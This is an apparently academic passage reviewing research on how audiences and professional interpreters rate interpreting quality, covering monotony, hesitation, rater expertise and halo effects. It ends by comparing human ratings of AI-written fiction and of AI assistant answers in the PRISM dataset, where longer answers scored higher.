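People's stated priorities also depend on which other criteria are in the questionnaire. Collados Aís suspected that intonation does badly in surveys because it appears beside accuracy and cohesion, which people feel obliged to put first. So her questionnaire for the teachers at Jaén asked only about intonation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of monotony on a negative assessment at 3.47 and the influence of lively intonation on a positive one at 3.93. Nobody chose the lowest answer to either question.

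She concludes that the usual dominance of content over delivery does not appear when people consider intonation by itself. That goes too far, because a questionnaire about one criterion cannot show how people rank it against others. The same teachers might have rated accuracy at 4.9 if asked. Answering many questions about intonation probably also persuades people that it matters. The answers do show that people can rank intonation near the bottom of a list without thinking it trivial.

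Of six features of monotony, a lack of distinction between sentences annoyed the teachers most (3.67) and slow speech least (1.86). Many listeners rely on intonation to hear where one idea stops and the next begins, so part of what surveys classify as delivery helps convey the content. Yet when the teachers rated how monotony affected them, boredom scored highest (3.92), followed by tiredness (3.69) and extra effort (3.50), while difficulty in understanding scored only 2.64.

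The teachers were less successful at predicting how monotony changes ratings, if the listening-order experiment is a fair guide. When asked which other marks monotony would affect, they put cohesion first (3.60) and accuracy second (3.53), well ahead of pleasantness of voice (2.73). In the experiment, cohesion and accuracy were among the scores that changed least. The experiment's participants were different people, so this comparison doesn't directly test how well the teachers know their own rating habits. But the teachers' answers fit a plausible theory of what intonation is for, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to answer from such a theory.

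## Whether poor delivery harms understanding or only the score

The teachers at Jaén said that monotonous interpreting bored and tired them more than it kept them from understanding. Whether they were right affects how we should read the low marks that monotonous and hesitant interpreters get. If a delegate who asks for content takes in less of it because the interpreter is monotonous, her lower overall mark is consistent with her stated priorities. If she takes in as much as she would have from a livelier interpreter, she is penalising something she said hardly mattered.

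A few researchers have therefore given listeners a comprehension test as well as a rating form.

### Three ways to lose marks

Suppose one group hears a lively interpretation and a comparable group hears the same words in a monotone. Everyone answers 20 questions about the speech, then rates how well they understood it and how accurate the interpreter was, on scales where 7 is best. The averages below are invented.

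| Version and its effect | Test score (of 20) | Felt understanding | Accuracy mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively version | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Monotone: listeners understand less | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Monotone: listeners only feel they understand less | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Monotone: listeners only mark accuracy down | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Listeners who understand less have lost some of the content they say they value most. The interpreter did serve them badly, although they are wrong to mark down accuracy, because the words were the same. Listeners who only feel they understand less have learned just as much, but they may still have a fair complaint if they had to concentrate harder. Those in the last row know they followed the speech and lower the accuracy mark anyway, perhaps because they take a flat voice as a sign of carelessness, as the lens model would predict.

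The accuracy mark is 4 in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish them with a rating form alone. Most of the experiments described so far used only a rating form.

### Interpreting compared with reading aloud

An interpreter's intonation could plausibly harm understanding. Listeners use pitch to predict how a sentence will continue, but interpreters often don't know that themselves. Holub reports that Barbara Ahrens found six professionals interpreting from English into German spoke in fairly short units and often ended them on a medium or high pitch, in case the speaker had more to say. A listener who expects the voice to fall at the end of a thought may then miss the break.

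Shlesinger (1994), in *Intonation in the production and perception of simultaneous interpretation*, identified the typical features of interpreters' intonation, then tested their combined effect on comprehension and recall by comparing interpreted passages with read-aloud versions. The results indicated that unusual intonation and stress can make an interpretation harder to understand. But Shlesinger counted duration and speed as intonation, along with pitch and accent. Reading aloud changes all of these, so the experiment tested delivery as a whole and could not show how much of the harm came from flat pitch.

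Lenglet and Michaux (2020), in *The impact of simultaneous-interpreting prosody on comprehension*, made a similar comparison and got a different result. An interpreter translated a 20-minute German lecture into French and later read a transcript of the interpretation aloud. The listeners were 47 people who knew something about the subject and 40 who knew less. When Lenglet and Michaux analysed the recordings, they found that the interpretation was more monotonous and less steady in speed, with more hesitations and more pauses mid-phrase. The reading was livelier and had almost no hesitations.

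People who heard the interpretation were therefore exposed to several delivery faults at once, yet the comprehension test showed no significant harm. Any harm should have been easiest to find among the 40 listeners who knew less about the subject, because they were less able to guess what a badly stressed sentence meant.

In *Efectos de la entonación monótona sobre la recuperación de la información* (2001), Collados Aís found that monotonous intonation reduced how much information listeners could recall. She divided 42 university teachers of law, political science and sociology and 15 professional interpreters into three groups, which watched videos with different intonation. The set-up is much the same as in her 1998 experiment, and the participants may well be the same people. If they were, the listeners who marked the monotonous interpreter down had also retained less of the speech, which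 makes their low marks easier to defend. Recall is not quite the same as understanding, though, because a bored listener may follow every sentence and remember few of them an hour later.

### Why editing a recording is a cleaner test

Researchers at the University of Vienna edited recordings with Praat, a speech analysis program, to change one feature of delivery at a time. If an actor had performed the text again in a monotone, more than the pitch would have changed, so a lower test score could have had another cause. Praat displays the pitch of a voice as a row of dots, which a researcher can move up or down individually without changing the words, pauses, speed or loudness. Researchers can also insert a hesitation or cut a pause without changing the intonation. Kellett and Riccardi (2010) highlight this control in their *Editorial* for the journal issue that carried two of the Vienna experiments.

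Large edits sound artificial, so the Vienna group kept both versions within what a professional might plausibly produce. The project's final report, published by its funder, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), acknowledges that this limited the changes. Listeners heard an interpreter who was only somewhat dull or somewhat hesitant. A very monotonous interpreter could do more harm than these experiments detected.

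### When only the pitch changes

Holub played a recorded interpretation of an English lecture on post-modern marketing to 63 advanced marketing students in Vienna. They listened through headphones in a lecture room, where they could see an interpreter in a booth pretending to interpret. Holub matched the students by their marks from the previous semester and randomly assigned them to the lively or the monotonous version. The analysis covers the 49 students whose native language was German.

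The editing reduced the standard deviation of the pitch by about a quarter, from 45.8 to 34 hertz. It also lowered the average pitch from 210.6 to 194.2 hertz. In a pretest, 22 other students rated the monotonous version only slightly less lively than the original.

Students who heard the lively version scored 9.8 out of 19 on the comprehension test, and those who heard the monotonous one scored 8.1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). From Holub's figures, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so monotony could have lowered scores by as much as 3.7 points or raised them very slightly. Holub fairly describes the result as a strong tendency, but the paper's conclusion that monotony can harm comprehension is stronger than the main test supports.

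Holub also points to the first of the three days of testing, when the gap was wider, at 9.8 against 6.5. This is weak support, because each group had only seven people and the reported test statistic (t = 2.15) falls just short of the usual threshold of 2.18. The first day also accounts for much of the overall gap. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference on the other two days was only about 1.1 points.

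This result seems to conflict with the one from Lenglet and Michaux, but the two are compatible. A gap can be expressed in standard deviations of the test scores, which makes different tests comparable. With groups of 24 and 25, Holub's gap was

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 1.69 × √(1/24 + 1/25) = 0.48

or about half a standard deviation. If poor delivery did that much harm to Lenglet and Michaux's listeners, and half of the 87 heard each version, a standard test would have detected it only about 60 percent of the time. A real effect of this size could therefore easily produce a near miss in Vienna and no significant result in the larger experiment. So could an effect of zero, with some bad luck in Vienna.

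Comprehension tests of this kind can detect larger differences. In another part of the Vienna project, which had a similar design, listeners understood a lecture in non-native English significantly less well than a professional interpretation of it into German, according to the FWF report. The interpreter's intonation probably has a modest effect on what an audience learns compared with the choice of language.

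Evidence from outside interpreting also suggests that flat intonation does some harm. Holub cites several speech perception studies in which flattening the pitch made speech harder to understand. Mira (2011) played recorded stories to 92 children aged four and five. The children answered significantly more questions correctly when the reader was expressive, although expressiveness explained only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Young children may need an expressive voice more than marketing students do, and practised listeners can sometimes do without one. In a 2001 study by Kilian Seeber, also cited by Holub, interpreters who heard a monotonous speaker anticipated the verb more often than those who heard a livelier one, perhaps because they worked harder to make up for the missing cues.

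On balance, the evidence suggests that poor intonation slightly reduces listeners' understanding. Shlesinger, Collados Aís and Holub all found results in that direction, and Lenglet and Michaux's result doesn't rule this out. Listeners who give a monotonous interpreter a somewhat lower overall mark may do so because they missed some of the content.

There is less evidence that this loss explains the low marks. Holub concludes that monotony also worsened the students' assessment of the interpreter, but bases this on a correlation of 0.4 between how lively they found the interpretation and how they rated the performance. This doesn't compare the two groups' marks. The same correlation would appear if students who liked the interpreter rated both liveliness and performance higher, whichever version they heard (a halo effect). Holub also doesn't report whether the students who learned least gave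 the lowest marks, as we would expect if they were marking the interpreter down for what they had missed.

### When only the pauses and hesitations change

Hesitation is more likely to affect only the score. It lowered accuracy marks heavily in Garzone's study and in the 2007 Granada programme, but it is less obvious why it would stop listeners from understanding. A pause may even give them time to catch up.

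Rennert (2010), in *The impact of fluency on the subjective assessment of interpreting quality*, tested 47 business students specialising in marketing as part of the same Vienna project. She had a professional interpret the speech several times and made two versions from the most fluent interpretation. For the smoother version, she removed hesitations, false starts and loud breaths, and moved pauses to the natural breaks between phrases. For the less fluent version, she put pauses and hesitations in the middle of phrases, lengthened some sounds and added false starts. Both versions had the same wording, voice and intonation.

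The students came to an ordinary class and learned only then that they would hear a guest lecture on video. Rennert told them that the questionnaire would assess the interpretation, not their knowledge. They answered 11 comprehension questions, then rated the interpreter's fluency, their own understanding of the content, and how accurately the interpreter had conveyed it.

The 47 raters could not hear the original speech, so they could not check accuracy. Only five pointed this out, and two of those gave a mark anyway. The other 42 answered without comment, although even trained assessors who have the original miss errors.

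The students rated the less fluent version significantly worse for fluency (p = 0.021), but individual ratings varied. Nine of the 23 who heard the less fluent version gave it one of the two best marks for fluency, and seven of the 24 who heard the smooth version gave it a lower mark.

Rennert therefore regrouped the students by how fluent they had found the interpretation. Those who found it less fluent also tended to mark its accuracy lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Regrouping also gives up the design's main advantage, the random assignment of students to recordings, because students who found the interpreter fluent may differ in other ways from those who didn't. For example, a generous marker will give high marks for both fluency and accuracy, even if neither influences the other. Comparing the accuracy marks for the two recordings would have been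 more convincing, but Rennert doesn't report that comparison.

The correlations are still useful for telling a feeling of poor understanding apart from a lower accuracy mark.

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fluency and accuracy | 0.343 |
| Fluency and felt understanding | 0.164 |
| Felt understanding and accuracy | 0.533 |

Students who thought the interpreter hesitant seem to have doubted the interpreter's accuracy even when they felt they had followed the lecture. Their ratings of fluency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.34. If hesitations lowered the accuracy rating only by making listeners feel that they had understood less, that correlation should be roughly the product of each rating's correlation with felt understanding, 0.164 × 0.533 = 0.09. Among students who felt they had understood equally well, the correlation between fluency and accuracy would still be about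 0.31 (a new calculation from Rennert's figures). With 47 people, each correlation could be off by almost 0.3, so this is only weak evidence.

Rennert's 2010 paper leaves out the comprehension scores, which she kept for separate publication. In *Solving the riddle of interpreting quality*, Barranco-Droege (2020) introduces Rennert's later chapter on both ratings and comprehension, and describes the results as compatible with earlier signs that delivery influences how users rate content, which again concerns ratings. The FWF report does mention comprehension, but it groups monotony with disfluency and says only that the altered versions "tended to" be harder to understand. Holub's result on monotony could justify that wording by itself, so the report is poor evidence that disfluency harms comprehension.

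Lenglet and Michaux's experiment is more informative, because their interpreted version contained many more hesitations than the version read aloud, yet listeners' understanding was not significantly worse. In the earlier experiment by Christodoulides and Lenglet, translation students thought the more fluent, read-aloud version was more accurate. The two experiments suggest that hesitant delivery can lower an interpreter's marks for accuracy without greatly reducing how much the audience understands, but both also varied intonation, so they don't isolate the effect of hesitation.

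### When listeners think they have understood badly

Hesitation could lower ratings by making listeners feel lost, even if they understand just as much. Students in Rennert's study who heard the less fluent version gave a worse median rating for how well they had understood it, though she reports no significance test for the difference. To test whether that feeling affects how people judge the interpreter, a researcher has to change the feeling while keeping the interpretation the same.

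In *Scapegoating the interpreter for listeners' dissatisfaction with their level of understanding* (2015), Andrew Cheung had 173 Cantonese speakers listen to a simultaneous interpretation by someone with a non-native accent and answer 20 comprehension questions. Each listener then saw a score on a screen. One group saw their real scores, but Cheung secretly added two points to the scores of a second group and took two points off those of a third. Everyone then rated the quality of the interpretation.

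Listeners who saw lowered scores rated the interpretation significantly differently from those who saw their real scores, and Cheung concludes that they blamed the interpreter for their poor results. Raising the scores made no significant difference, so listeners apparently didn't credit the interpreter for good results.

All three groups heard the same interpretation, so neither its content nor its delivery can explain the difference. A false belief about how well they had understood was enough to produce it. Their reaction was partly reasonable, because someone who paid attention and then sees a low score has some reason to suspect that the interpretation was unclear, and these listeners could not have known that Cheung had changed the scores. It is also uncertain whether they would have blamed an interpreter with a native accent, because everyone heard the same foreign accent.

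Without a test score, conference delegates judge how well they have understood by how the listening felt, and either a hesitant interpreter or a badly organised speech could leave them feeling lost. This may partly explain why felt understanding and accuracy marks were correlated in Rennert's study, although distrust of the interpreter could also have made students less sure of what they had understood.

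The evidence on fluency best supports the conclusion that poor fluency lowers the accuracy mark with little or no loss of understanding. Listeners may also give a lower mark because they feel they understood less, but Rennert's correlations suggest that this feeling accounts for only a small part of the penalty. It looks more like a bias to mark accuracy down for hesitation than to give a monotonous interpreter a lower overall mark.

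However, these experiments used single speeches, and Lenglet and Michaux's lasted 20 minutes. Most people can concentrate through 20 minutes of hesitations if they know that questions will follow. They may not manage it on the second afternoon of a congress, and delegates who stop listening miss the content even if the interpreting is accurate.

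## How audiences and professionals differ as judges

Interpreters know far more about interpreting than audiences do, and they are easier to survey because their associations keep lists of members. If they want what audiences want and rate interpretations as audiences do, researchers and employers could ask them instead. According to Pöchhacker, Bühler believed in 1986 that her criteria reflected what users required as well as what fellow interpreters required, although her questionnaire was about sponsoring candidates for AIIC. Kurz doubted that interpreters could speak for users, so she asked audiences about the same criteria.

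### What interpreters say matters

Of the 47 interpreters Bühler surveyed, 96 percent called sense consistency highly important, and 83 percent said the same of logical cohesion. Most also considered it highly important that colleagues be reliable (81 percent) and prepare thoroughly (73 percent). Kurz left qualities like these out of her user surveys, so interpreters and users can be compared only on what a listener can hear.

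Later researchers made interpreters choose between criteria. For *Interpreters' Perception of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Factors Affecting Quality*, Chiaro and Nocella (2004) emailed about 1,000 interpreters asking them to rank nine criteria without ties, and 286 replied. They ranked consistency with the original first, followed by completeness and logical cohesion. Fluency, terminology and grammar were in the middle, and style, voice and accent came last. In a 1989 study that Pöchhacker describes, Gourevich and Mateeff showed 50 experienced interpreters 28 cards, one for each pair of eight criteria, and asked which criterion mattered more. The interpreters judged correctness and usefulness more important than the qualities of sound.

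Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger (2010) ran by far the largest survey, reported in *Survey on quality and role*. In 2008 they invited nearly all AIIC members to answer an online questionnaire, and 704 (28.5 percent) did. The table shows the share of respondents who gave each criterion the top rating, alongside Bühler's figures.

| Criterion | Bühler, 1986 (47) | AIIC members, 2008 (704) |
|---|---|---|
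| Sense consistency | 96% | 88% |
| Logical cohesion | 83% | 75% |
| Fluency | 49% | 71% |
| Correct terminology | 49% | 61% |
| Correct grammar | 48% | 54% |
| Completeness | 47% | 48% |
| Appropriate style | 17% | 36% |
| Lively intonation | not on the list | 28% |
| Pleasant voice | 28% | 28% |
| Keeping up with the speaker | not on the list | 15% |
| Native accent | 23% | 14% |

Fluency rose 22 points to third place. With only 47 respondents, Bühler's figure for fluency has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the rise is too large for that alone to explain. The order of the questionnaire may have contributed. Bühler listed fluency third, grammar seventh and terminology eighth, while the 2008 questionnaire opened with fluency, terminology and grammar, and all three gained. Completeness moved from sixth on the list to last, and its share barely changed. This fits Macdonald's warning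 that people favour what they read first. But order can't be the whole explanation, because style's share doubled even though it was near the end of both lists. Still, Chiaro and Nocella's interpreters ranked completeness second and fluency fourth, so it isn't certain that the profession as a whole now values fluency above completeness.

Interpreters, like users, adjust their criteria to the occasion. Forty-three percent of the AIIC members said the importance of the criteria depended on the type of meeting, and another 18 percent thought it might. Their comments suggest that the type of meeting mainly affects the importance of form and delivery. Of the 63 who mentioned broadcasting, for example, 46 percent considered keeping up with the speaker very important there. The members generally thought sense consistency and cohesion mattered equally everywhere.

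### Grammar and terminology

Interpreters rate quality criteria as more important than users do. On Kurz's four-point scale, the averages De Gregoris reproduces are 3.44 for Bühler's interpreters, 3.06 for the Council of Europe delegates, 3.0 for the doctors and 2.8 for the engineers. But the groups were judging for different purposes. An interpreter deciding whether to sponsor a colleague for a professional association has reason to be strict about every criterion, while a delegate only needs to follow the meeting.

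The widest gap is for grammar, which interpreters rated at 3.38 and engineers at 2.03. Nearly half the interpreters called it highly important, while none of the engineers did. Subtracting each group's overall average from its score on each criterion shows what the group favours regardless of how demanding it is. The results below are a new calculation from Kurz's averages.

| Criterion | Interpreters | Doctors | Engineers | Delegates |
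|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense consistency | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Logical cohesion | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Correct terminology | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Fluency | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Completeness | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Correct grammar | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Pleasant voice | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Native accent | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

Most of the gap between interpreters and users disappears when their criteria are compared by rank order. The interpreters' order correlates at 0.95 with the doctors', 0.90 with the engineers' and 0.83 with the delegates'. Interpreters still care relatively more about grammar, and users about terminology. Both preferences make sense. Bad grammar is professionally embarrassing for an interpreter. An engineer can easily correct a wrong verb ending in her head, but the wrong name for a component may leave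 her thinking about a different part of the machine.

Interpreters may not know how much audiences care about terminology. It was among the top three criteria for all of Kurz's audiences, and wrong terms annoyed Kopczynski's users more than anything else. The interpreters Chiaro and Nocella surveyed ranked it only in the middle. Chiaro and Nocella were surprised, and suggested that the average delegate might not expect terminological precision. An organiser who relied on interpreters to judge what audiences want would get the broad order of criteria right but might spend too little on glossaries.

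### One minute of audio

Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger also asked the interpreters they surveyed to rate a one-minute recording of a young professional, a native speaker of German, interpreting into English. They randomly assigned each respondent a lively or a monotonous version to rate from 1 to 6. The 290 who heard the lively version gave it 3.84 on average, and the 277 who heard the monotonous one gave it 3.68.

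They call the difference statistically significant. Their averages and standard deviations give

t = (3.84 − 3.68) / √(0.99²/290 + 1.06²/277) = 1.86

which falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It passes a one-sided test, which is defensible because they had predicted that the lively version would do better. Either way the effect is small, at about 0.16 standard deviations, and it is hardly a sign that interpreters misreport their priorities. They had placed intonation eighth of 11 criteria, and one would expect a criterion in eighth place to make a small difference. Interpreters in the 1998 Granada experiment reacted to monotony much more strongly, but they heard more than a minute of it. Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger expect that a normal turn of up to 30 minutes would also have produced a larger penalty.

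The youngest third of interpreters barely penalized monotony, rating the lively version 3.86 and the monotonous one 3.84, while the penalty was 0.21 in each of the two older groups. If experience helped judges look past delivery, the oldest interpreters should have had the smallest penalty. Interpreters with a degree in interpreting or translation rated the lively version higher than those without one (3.91 against 3.61), but the two groups rated the monotonous version almost identically. Training may therefore teach people to appreciate good intonation more than to mark down bad intonation.

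These subgroups are much smaller than the full sample, so the differences between them are uncertain. Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger also conclude that women are more receptive to intonation, because women rated the lively version 0.21 points higher than the monotonous one, while men rated it 0.03 points lower. If a quarter of the raters were men, as in the survey overall, about 70 men heard each version. The margin of error on the difference between men's ratings of the two versions is then about 0.35 points, so men could easily be as receptive to intonation as women.

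The raters' native language made more than three times as much difference to the ratings as the intonation did. Native speakers of English gave the recording 3.30 on average, and native speakers of German gave it 3.84. The English speakers were presumably quicker to notice anything foreign in the interpreter's English. In the 2025 experiment on silent pauses in trainees' English, the American judges were also slightly stricter about fluency than the Persian ones. Some of the strictness that looks like professional expertise may therefore come from knowing the language well, as most audiences do.

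Some interpreters declined to rate the recording, writing that it was unfair or impossible to judge a colleague without hearing the original. In contrast, nearly all of Rennert's business students rated accuracy without the original. The tasks differed, because the interpreters only had to give a general impression, but knowing what one can't judge may be an advantage of expertise.

### Whether specialists are less swayed by monotony

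The 2010 experiment had no audience group, so it can't show whether users would have reacted more strongly than interpreters. Collados Aís compared listeners with different amounts of knowledge about interpreting in her 2016 study of intonation. She expected a monotonous voice to lower the other marks given by listeners with little or moderate knowledge. Her most knowledgeable group were the six specialists who rated 30 interpretations from the European Parliament.

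The specialists gave the five most monotonous interpretations lower average marks than the five least monotonous for intonation (1.97 against 3.28), overall quality (2.28 against 3.43) and reliability (2.55 against 3.69). Their overall mark fell by about 0.9 points for every point lost on intonation, compared with about 0.6 among the 18 less specialised listeners at Granada. Differences in content may again explain part of this, but nothing here suggests that the specialists were better than others at ignoring the interpreter's voice.

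Collados Aís nevertheless thinks the order of the marks supports her expectation. The specialists always gave intonation the lowest mark, while the less specialised listeners put it below the overall mark when the interpreter was monotonous and above it when she was lively. However, the specialists may never have heard an interpreter they considered lively, since even the five they rated highest for intonation averaged only 3.28. They might also have put intonation above the overall mark if they had heard the Granada control recording.

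The groups were also not very different. The people with "little or average" knowledge included two university specialists in interpreting and some final-year interpreting students. The six specialists belonged to a research group on interpreting quality and probably knew the earlier findings about monotony. A fair test would have both groups rate the same recordings, including one of an accurate but dull interpreter.

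### Checking an interpretation against the original

Professionals' strongest claim to be better judges is that they can tell whether an interpretation is faithful, but this is hard to do by ear. In Gile's classroom experiment on consecutive interpreting, the student assessors understood both languages very well and the speech lasted less than two minutes, but they missed errors that they called flagrant once someone pointed them out.

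Gile's explanation is that listeners forget the exact wording of a sentence after about a second and keep only its general meaning. Simultaneous interpreting makes it even harder to compare the original with the translation, because listeners hear both at once. They can probably compare only samples of a second or two, and they miss what comes next while doing so. Interpreters may have better working memories than other people, as a 1995 study that Gile cites found, but they cannot replay a sentence either.

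In *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation*, Gile (1999) then tested professionals. He used three minutes of a speech about street children, given at UNESCO and interpreted into French by someone with more than 15 years' experience. Some judges read transcripts of the speech and the interpretation. Others read the original and heard the interpretation one sentence at a time. The judges marked every error or omission they found, and most also rated fidelity from 1 to 5.

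| Judges | Errors and omissions reported | Fidelity mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: interpreters | 6.86 | 3.9 |
| Reading: doctoral students | 9.25 | 3.5 |
| Listening: interpreters | 2.89 | 4.31 |
| Listening: translation and interpreting students | 4.29 | 4.23 |
| Listening: four other academics | 4.5 | 4.5 |

(Gile also gives 4.9 errors for the interpreters who read. That figure may cover only the 15 who rated fidelity, since another 13 only marked errors.)

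Interpreters demand more than users in surveys, but here they reported fewer faults than anyone else in the same condition. Gile had expected them to be lenient. Interpreters learn to leave some things out on purpose, such as a speaker's announcement that statistics will follow, to make listening easier. Their colleagues therefore see good technique in omissions that outsiders see as gaps. The difference in fidelity marks is less certain. Among the readers it is only 0.4 points, and with 15 interpreters and 12 students the margin of error is probably about half a point. Among the listeners there is almost no difference.

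Interpreters also disagreed with one another. Those who read the transcripts reported between 0 and 33 errors, the widest range of any group. Fidelity ratings did not closely match error counts either. One judge reported 12 errors and gave the top rating, while another reported three errors and gave a rating of 3. Gile suggests that judges may struggle to separate fidelity from the quality of the language. Several readers underlined a phrase as an error, then removed the underlining because they decided the problem was stylistic.

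Whether the judges read or listened mattered at least as much as who they were. Interpreters who listened reported fewer than half as many errors as those who read, and they gave higher marks for the same words. Politeness may explain part of this, because the voice they heard was Gile's and he was standing in front of them. He had re-recorded the interpretation to protect the interpreter's identity, though he had explained this so that the listeners would feel free to criticise. An employer who wants to assess fidelity therefore gains little by having a professional listen from the audience. The professional needs a transcript, preferably along with a second judge and an agreed definition of an error. Gile warns, however, that a transcript may exaggerate faults of style that nobody would notice in speech.

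### When good interpreters are both accurate and fluent

If judges can barely check accuracy by ear, they may rely on fluency instead. In their 2017 experiment, Yu and van Heuven had ten raters score 12 trainees, each of whom interpreted the same Chinese speech into English twice. They report in *Quantitative Correlates as Predictors of Judged Fluency in Consecutive Interpreting* (2021) that judged fluency and judged accuracy were strongly and significantly correlated.

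This looks like a halo effect, but the more fluent interpretations may also have been more accurate. Seven of the trainees were undergraduates and five were master's students, and the master's students were more fluent. If they were also more accurate, the two sets of marks would rise together even with perfect judges. All the trainees were also more fluent the second time, when they already knew the speech and had probably understood it better. Garzone, by contrast, tried to keep fidelity at least as high on the hesitant tape as on the fluent one.

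The result may even explain how teachers come to distrust hesitation. A trainee who stumbles has often failed to understand the speaker, so fluency is a fairly good guide to trainees' accuracy. It is probably a worse guide for professionals, who may pause to build a better sentence. An examiner who learned in the classroom to treat hesitation as a sign of error could then judge it too harshly at a conference, though nobody seems to have tested this.

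Yu and van Heuven's raters did judge some aspects of delivery separately. Their fluency marks correlated with measurable features of timing, most strongly with the number of syllables per second excluding false starts and repetitions, but not with the speaker's pitch range. If a general impression had governed every mark, livelier voices should have earned higher fluency marks.

In the 2025 experiment with trainees' speech, removing the silent pauses raised fluency marks more among experts than among lay judges. The researchers report gains of 1.80 points for experts and 1.03 for lay judges on a nine-point scale. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the reported average gain of 0.71 for all judges, because an overall average can't be lower than both group averages. The direction of the difference is probably more reliable than its size, and it suggests that experts had noticed the pauses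 more and marked them down more heavily.

### Expert and general readers of fiction

Research on AI-generated fiction offers a larger comparison. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five collections of ratings, in which 101 readers rated 1,471 stories by people and AI models. The readers included critics, professional writers, literature students, business students and online workers.

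Marco and colleagues used each reader's ratings to estimate what that reader valued, much as a researcher estimates derived weights. They did not ask readers directly. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, using 17 measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary. They then recorded how much the model relied on each feature and used these results to sort the readers into two groups, without using information about expertise.

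Most of the general readers were in the group whose ratings depended on sentence length, complex clauses, vocabulary and readability. Most of the critics and professional writers were in the other group, where the variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone counted for more. So the experts also responded to form, but to different features of it, including rhythm, which is similar to delivery in speech.

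However, the two groups mostly read different stories. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI's in 58 percent of comparisons. Critics compared work by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's and preferred the AI's in 13 percent. In another collection, experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by three AI models and chose the AI's in only 2 percent. These results can't show that experts are harder on AI, because the experts were comparing it with much better human writers. The AI models are also several generations old.

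Rating different texts can also distort the derived weights, just as fidelity seems unimportant when every interpreter is accurate. If the synopses hardly differed in rhythm, rhythm could not have influenced the business students' ratings, however much they enjoy it. The ten literature students provide a partial check, because they all rated stories from a single collection, yet some fell into the general readers' group and others into the experts'. Readers of similar material can therefore differ in what they reward, but measuring how much of the difference between critics and general readers comes from expertise would require an experiment in which both groups rate the same stories.

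### Whether interpreters can stand in for users

Expertise seems mainly to change which details of form people notice and care about. It doesn't make them consistently stricter. Interpreters ask for more in surveys but can be more forgiving when a colleague omits something. The evidence that expertise protects people from the halo effect is even weaker. In the 1998 study, both interpreters and law teachers gave the monotonous interpreter lower ratings, and no later study has had professionals and users rate the same recordings and found the professionals clearly less affected.

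A professional with a transcript can judge whether an interpretation was faithful, which an audience can't. But professionals are poor judges of things that depend on the user's own work or comfort, such as which technical terms matter or whether a voice is tiring after two hours. An organiser could have two interpreters check a sample of the transcript for faithfulness and ask the delegates about everything else.

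## What people say they want from AI assistants and how they rate the answers

Most interpreting studies either surveyed one group and collected ratings from another, or had each listener rate only one or two interpretations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems. It contains conversations with AI models, collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first used sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations each. In every conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening question, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

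After each conversation, participants rated their favourite answer on the same attributes and said how much each had mattered in their choice. PRISM therefore contains an expectation survey, an assessment study and people's explanations of their choices, all from the same participants. Kirk and colleagues found that the explanations closely matched the performance ratings, except on safety, but both were only weakly related to the survey answers. They thought the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the weak relationship.

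About 60 percent of the conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject, because the researchers asked for such topics. An answer about abortion or religion often has no simple fact to check. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, so that length would not influence the ratings.

### The influence of length

Length influenced the ratings anyway. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 PRISM answers by 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. They measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were text proxies, meant to stand in for the seven attributes in the survey. The other five, including length, had no counterpart there. They then estimated

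score = conversation average + Σ bₖxₖ + model + position + error

Here xₖ is how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the other answers to the same question on feature k, and bₖ is the feature's derived weight in points. The equation also adjusts for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Because each conversation has its own average, a generous marker or an easy question doesn't distort the weights.

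| Attribute in the survey | Stated importance (0–100) | Text proxy | Derived weight of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the question | 3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | No cut-off endings, repetition or invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Caution phrases | 0.05 |
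| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | Viewpoint phrases | 0.65 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Range of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |

People rank content near the top of what they want from AI assistants, as conference delegates do for interpreting. The rank correlation between their stated priorities and the weights derived from ratings is only 0.21 (a new calculation from these figures), but some of the proxies are too crude to show what people prioritize. For example, an answer full of invented dates would score well on the proxy for factuality.

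Length had more weight than any of the seven proxies. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher when the other features were equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusals or reminders that the writer was only an AI took off 2.14. Length mattered more when the question was long or the topic controversial. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, its effect fell to 1.84 points.

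The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven proxies. All 12 features, together with which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores between answers in the same conversation.

### Whether longer answers are better

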